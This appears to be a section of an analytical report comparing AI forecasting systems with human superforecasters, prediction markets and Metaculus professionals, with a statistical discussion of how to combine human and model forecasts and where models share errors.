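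More recent evidence suggests that superforecasters can beat market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better) on 16 contests, assuming that the Democrat won a close race in Alaska. Iowa alone accounts for about 0.006 of the 0.015 gap, because the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%. Good Judgment chose the comparison and did the scoring.

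By August 2026, Dominus could test 527 entries against the market's price on the day forecasts were due. With that many entries, some will do well by luck. After a correction for this, 442 were worse than the market and none were clearly better. This was a hard standard, because the price was ten days newer than the one forecasters saw.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Dominus argues that they should be judged without the correction because others had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but less fair for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it ranked first on largely the same data.

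Cassi beat the market by 0.022, with a standard error of about 0.009. If 90 entries had no real advantage and each had independent luck of that size, the best of them would typically also appear to beat the market by 0.022. Entries that answer the same questions share much of their luck, so the best entry's lead from luck alone would be smaller, but chance could still account for a good part of Cassi's margin. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is 0.005, less than half its own standard error.

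### Metaculus puts both on the same questions

Metaculus's FutureEval avoids several of these problems. Professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions over the same period, and Metaculus chooses which systems to compare based on their results on other questions.

Metaculus reports that 173 systems competed on 297 scored questions in its spring 2026 season, which ran from January to April. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the questions. Unlike the systems, they could see one another's forecasts and comments.

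Metaculus ranked the systems on the 198 questions that the professionals did not answer and formed a team from the top ten. A system that got lucky on those questions would bring none of that luck to the 99 that counted. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was its median, and the score was

100 × ln(systems' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If an event happens after the professionals said 80% and the systems 70%, the systems score 100 ln(0.7/0.8) = −13. Zero means a tie.

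| Season | Systems' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave a 70% probability to the outcome that occurred, the systems typically gave it 57%. With a score of −1.25, the systems would have given it 69%, a difference that would rarely change a decision.

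Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as spring's in the professionals' favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time (*p* = 0.247). For summer, Wilson reports a two-sided *p* of 0.935, which is the basis for the last interval in the table. If results varied between questions as much as they did in spring, it would take about 850 shared questions, or eight or nine seasons, to show that a lead of 1.25 was not due to chance.

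The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be luck. The typical difference between the two teams on a single question also fell, from about 42 points in spring 2025 to about 18 a year later, so their forecasts became much more alike, though easier questions could have contributed.

Better models and better search tools can explain most of the gain. Metaculus estimates that leading models improve by about 0.9 points a month. In autumn 2025, the five best systems with extra steps for research and checking beat the same models answering a single prompt by 5 to 11 points. Adding this advantage to the model improvement over the nine or ten months between the two seasons gives about 13 to 20 points, compared with an actual gain of 19. The sum is rough because some 2025 systems already had such steps, and Metaculus measured these gains on a scale that compares each system with all other entrants.

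In spring the professionals did better than the systems on 64% of the questions, usually by a little. If each team were equally likely to win a question, the professionals would win that many only about once in 200 seasons. But many of the systems' wins were by larger margins, and a few large misses by the professionals erased most of their lead in the average score.

FutureEval also has limits. Its questions resolve within months. They come without a market price, but a system that searches the web may find a market on the same event. The professionals may use language models too, so FutureEval compares systems with people who have AI help.

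### One person or a team

ForecastBench compares each system with the median forecast of 39 people. A typical superforecaster working alone would probably score worse than that median, so a system that ties with it may already be better than most of the people in the group. But the systems often combine several answers too. xAI's January entry averaged eight answers, and Cassi's combined answers from several models.

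A reader of the institute's October results asked how the human forecasts would have done if they had been extremized. This probably would not have changed the ranking much, because the Good Judgment Project's extremizing formula helped superforecasters little.

Metaculus also compared individuals. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals outscored every system, and two systems narrowly outscored the tenth. In summer, four professionals outscored every system, and professionals held six of the top ten places. The spring comparison included 173 systems and only ten professionals, so there were many more chances for a system to reach the top by luck, which makes the professionals' results that season more impressive. However, the professionals could read one another's forecasts before submitting their own, while each system worked alone.

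The best single system in spring scored −4.5 against the team of professionals, and the ten best systems together scored −1.25. The difference could be due to chance, but someone who buys one system should expect it to do slightly worse than the ten did together.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people, but has since changed his mind. He calls the Cup results closer to an exhibition than a strict contest.

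Rankings in the Cup can mislead because most entrants answer few questions. A simple Metaculus system came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. Among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it would also have come 33rd, in the bottom half.

### Conditional questions and questions about AI

Results on ordinary questions may overstate how well language models forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, takes it as settled that models equal or beat top human forecasters on such questions. But he reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but still put the models behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

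It is also testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what would have happened either way. A game is much simpler than an economy, so success in the game would not show that a system can predict the effects of an AI law. The researchers hope that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be similar in the game and in the real world.

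The main published results give no separate score for questions about AI, so they don't show how well language models forecast AI progress. ForecastBench divides its results by where the questions come from, and FutureEval divides them by format. In spring 2026 the systems beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions, but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice questions, of which there were only nine.

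The few available examples suggest that AI forecasting systems, like people, tend to underestimate AI progress. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts as a solution, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90. One event can't establish a pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that a system with a good record on elections and car sales will forecast AI progress equally well.

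Forecasters have also struggled to predict how quickly AI forecasting would improve. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' ForecastBench score in 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Of these three forecasts, Cowen's looks the most accurate so far.

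An organiser could measure performance on AI questions directly, but this would take too long with FutureEval's current design. If its 99 shared questions were divided evenly among its 17 subject categories, only about six each season would be about AI. A round devoted to AI, with professionals and systems answering the same questions, would be much quicker. If results varied as much as they did in spring, about 50 resolved questions would be enough to detect a five-point gap. The round would need more questions if one new model could resolve many of them at once.

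## How should forecasts by people and by models be combined?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions, so an organiser can use both. Combining their forecasts improves the result only if the people and the systems make different mistakes.

Suppose that each of *n* forecasts has the same error variance, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their sum is made up of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives a formula like the one for crowd size, with the correlation in place of the shared part of the error:

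variance of the average = variance of one forecast × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The table sets the variance of one forecast at 1.

| Forecasts averaged | Models, *r* = 0.8 | People, *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Combining forecasts from ten such people removes nearly two-thirds of the error variance, while combining forecasts from ten such models is little better than using one. If each person is as accurate as each model, a combined forecast from even two of the people is more accurate than one from any number of the models.

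Suppose the organiser has all ten models and all ten people, and that a model's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with a person's. Giving the two groups equal weight produces a variance of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.37 from the people alone. The best weight for the ten models together is 12%, little more than one person's share, and it lowers the variance only to 0.36. If the correlation between models and people were 0.1, the best weight would be 27% and the variance would fall to 0.30. The models should get more weight if they are more accurate than the people.

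### How similar models' errors are

The figure of 0.8 is realistic for simple uses of models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without web access, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

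This overstates the similarity, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so chance in the outcome affects every forecaster's error. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50% and two forecasters miss it by about 10 points in independent directions. Their errors against the outcomes would still have a correlation of 0.96. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions. If all of that score is due to chance, removing it from the models' errors leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5, which is still high. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average.

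Metaculus found a similar pattern among complete systems in its spring 2026 tournament. The best system alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten systems scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at about 50 systems. Correlated errors explain why the gains stopped so early. With *r* at 0.8, the second system provides half of the improvement that averaging can bring. The formula predicts a plateau, so it doesn't explain the decline. Weaker systems probably caused it, because Metaculus added systems in order of rank.

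### Choosing models that differ

The best model to add to a team may not be the next most accurate one. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one.

The best combination used two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, but removing it lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were similar enough for one to replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination on the same questions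 they used to score it, and 1.7 points is a small gap for 113 questions, so the ranking could easily change on new ones.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used a statistical formula to choose the weights for 15 models without search. The formula gave more weight to models whose errors were unusual, and the weights depended little on each model's own accuracy. Nine of the 15 received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training ended, the simple average scored 0.313 and the formula 0.241, where lower is better and always saying 50% would score 0.25. The formula improved on a simple average that was worse than always saying 50%, but its own forecasts were only slightly better than that, so the result is weak evidence about how to combine good forecasts.

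Different models may also correct one another. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts improved when three different leading models reviewed each other's work, but not when three copies of one model did so. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a finding that giving each model different evidence encourages substantial revisions and prevents herding.

### How one system reaches a forecast

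AIA Forecaster, built by the hedge fund Bridgewater, combines several answers to the same question. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe four steps:

1. Ten agents, each a language model with a search tool, research the question separately. Each one chooses its next search after reading the last results, then gives a probability and its reasoning.
2. A supervisor model reads all ten answers and looks for disagreements, such as different figures for how often similar events have happened. It runs new searches to settle them.
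3. The supervisor gives a revised forecast and rates its own confidence. If its confidence is high, the revised forecast replaces the average of the ten. Otherwise the average stands.
4. A formula extremizes the result by a factor of about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%.

On ForecastBench questions from 2024, a single agent scored 0.118, the average of ten agents 0.114, the supervisor's version 0.1125 and the extremized forecast 0.108. Extremizing produced nearly half the total gain because the models had kept their forecasts too close to 50%. The supervisor's improvement over the average depended on its searches. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to weigh the ten answers without looking anything up, it gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.117, worse than the plain average.

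Cassi's system works similarly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. It breaks the question into smaller ones, filters the search results for relevance and date, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and gives the final forecast.

### Experiments that mixed people and machines

The largest experiment predates modern language models. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports a 10% gain in accuracy over a human-only baseline. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, the system behind one team's results. From April to November 2019, 547 people recruited online used SAGE to make forecasts, and 538 others used a separate site with no machine help. Both groups answered 398 questions. SAGE forecasters earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts.

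The machine forecasts came from simple statistical models that extended past data, such as a country's interest rates. SAGE randomly assigned people to see only the past data, to see the data and a model's forecast, or to adjust the model themselves. It then combined everyone's forecasts with the models'. On questions with suitable data, it gave one machine forecast as much weight as the forecasts of eight average people.

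The best SAGE forecast scored 0.307 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, and the best human-only forecast scored 0.340. Most of that gap came from SAGE's formula and its additional human forecasters, rather than from adding machine forecasts to the final mix. Applying the formula to the control group's forecasts produced 31% of the gain, and including SAGE's own forecasters raised that to 97%. The winning forecast therefore drew on about twice as many people as the baseline, some of whom had seen the machine's advice.

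Showing people the models' forecasts improved the group's combined score by 6%, and adding the models' forecasts directly improved it by 2% to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself. Seeing the models' forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, who may not have known when to trust them. People rarely used the controls for adjusting a model.

Bridgewater's test used a stronger human benchmark, the price in busy prediction markets. Alur and colleagues took 322 markets from spring 2025 and had the AIA Forecaster system forecast each one at five dates. The system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111 (lower is better), but a mixture of one-third system and two-thirds price scored 0.106. Adding a less accurate forecaster to a better one can improve the result if the two err on different questions.

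The gain is only 4%, and the 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 outcomes. Leaked answers could also have helped the system, since these markets had already closed. Alur and colleagues' checks for leaks on ForecastBench changed the score by less than 0.001, so leaks probably don't explain a gain of 0.005. The weights did not carry over to 76 easier market questions, where the system beat the price and adding the price made its forecasts slightly worse.

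Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people and programs trade in the same markets in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. In April 2023, participants traded on whether 30 published findings in six fields would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The programs, trained on 402 earlier replications, traded for 12 hours alongside researchers from each field, under Hanson's market-maker rule.

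The table gives the average distance between the final price and the outcome for the three fields that also had a market without programs. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.5.

| Field | People alone | People and programs | Programs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Average | 0.443 | 0.453 | 0.484 |

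Mixed markets beat the programs alone in four of the six fields, but people alone did slightly better on average than the mixed markets. Each field had only five studies, and a single study accounts for nearly all of the mixed markets' lead in sociology. The programs' forecasts also gave little information about individual studies. They gave all 30 findings between a 61% and 76% chance of replicating, and 17 of them replicated.

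A combined forecast can also be worse than the best single forecaster's. In a contest to predict the success of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best person with the best model did worse than the model alone. The comparison favours the model, because nobody knew which of the 20 models would be best until the results were in. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment by Abels and Lenaerts, in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and models beat groups of only people or only models.

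### Work that models could take over

Models may be most valuable on questions that people neglect. Benjamin and colleagues simulated neglect by deleting human forecasts at random, and found that accuracy fell less when machine forecasts were included. They also simulated moving people to where they were needed. Dropping the worst performers and limiting the number of forecasts on popular questions improved the Brier score from 0.397 to 0.375, using only 38% of the forecasts.

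Metaculus reports a cost of $1.40 per question for leading systems. At that rate, one forecast on each of SciCast's 800 questions would cost $1,120, and repeating them every week would cost about $4,900 a month, less than a third of what SciCast spent on prizes during its contest.

Weekly runs would also keep forecasts up to date, as long as the system searches for news. A model without search makes stale forecasts because its knowledge ends with its training text. In Alur and colleagues' live test on 64 markets, AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, far worse than always forecasting 50%.

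Conditional questions quickly become too numerous for people to answer, but a system could forecast all 1,024 scenarios in a tree of ten yes-or-no questions for about $1,400. Forecasting every pair of SciCast's 800 questions would cost about $450,000, so the organiser would still have to choose which pairs matter. Quality is a bigger problem than price, since models have done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. For now, it is sensible to let models draft the full set of forecasts and have people check the few that would change a decision.

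A model's forecasts can contradict each other, especially when it answers each question in a separate run. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites work by Paleka and colleagues on the logical consistency of models' forecasts. Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that a company will release a model by June and a 30% chance that it will do so by September. These forecasts are inconsistent because a release by June is also a release by September.

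Replacing both answers with 35% improves the total Brier score whatever happens.

| Outcome | Total score at 40% and 30% | Total score at 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Release by June | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Release between June and September | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| No release by September | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The repair takes little effort, and organisers can use it even on questions about 2050. WiseQ's program used the same principle to keep market prices consistent. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A system that always gave 50% to an event and 50% to its opposite would be consistent but uninformative.

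### When the mixture loses information

A model that copies the crowd's forecast can make the combined forecast overconfident if the organiser counts it as separate evidence. Treating a crowd's 70% and a copy of it as two independent pieces of evidence would raise the forecast to 84%.

Hiding the market price from a forecasting system makes its forecasts less accurate but more useful to combine with others. On ForecastBench's market questions, AIA Forecaster scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it (lower is better). An organiser could collect the forecast made without the price, combine it with the price afterwards, and measure how much each contributes.

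People can lose information in the same way by deferring to models. Chakravorti and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made the crowd perform worse. The correlation formula shows how this can happen. Suppose ten people and one model are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.3.

| Arrangement | Error variance of one person | Error variance of the combined forecast |
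|---|---|---|
| People forecast without the model | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Each person moves halfway to the model's forecast | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| People forecast without the model, and the organiser adds it as an eleventh forecast | 1.00 | 0.36 |

If ten people follow a model's advice when making their forecasts, each becomes more accurate, but all ten share the model's error. A much more accurate model would improve the crowd's forecast even when used this way, but adding the model's forecast afterwards with the right weight would still do better.

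There is little sign yet that this has happened on Metaculus. Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and found no significant movement towards the models' forecasts beyond what a shift towards the correct answers would explain. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the later forecasts were made just a few months after the launch.

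Model advice can still help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites an experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. An organiser can get both independent forecasts and the benefit of the model's advice by recording each person's forecast before showing them the model's, then letting them revise it.

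### Models forecasting AI

Models may have the same blind spots as the people whose writing they learned from. Spiro compared average errors in five subject areas and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' errors and those of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT. Both overestimated the chance of a yes on technology questions by about 25 percentage points. The human figure for technology comes from only 16 questions, and five subject areas are too few to establish a pattern. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI's benchmark scores, so lowering every forecast about AI to correct for overestimation would be a mistake.

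Outdated training text is another source of shared error among models. Douven lists September 2024 as the approximate end of GPT-5.4's training text, and forecasting systems were using that model in spring 2026. If METR's time horizons doubled every seven months over that period, which is slower than the recent pace, they grew about sixfold. A model that relied on its training text would therefore greatly underestimate current AI agents. Searching helps only if the model looks up what current agents can do instead of relying on that text.

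A model may also have learned its maker's view of the company's own products and rivals. FutureEval has asked questions that could reveal this, such as whether the US government would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. An organiser could put many such questions to models from several companies and check whether each model's forecasts favour its own maker. This would reveal a bias specific to one company, but not one that all the companies share. To detect a shared bias, the organiser also needs people to forecast the same questions, including those on which the models all agree.
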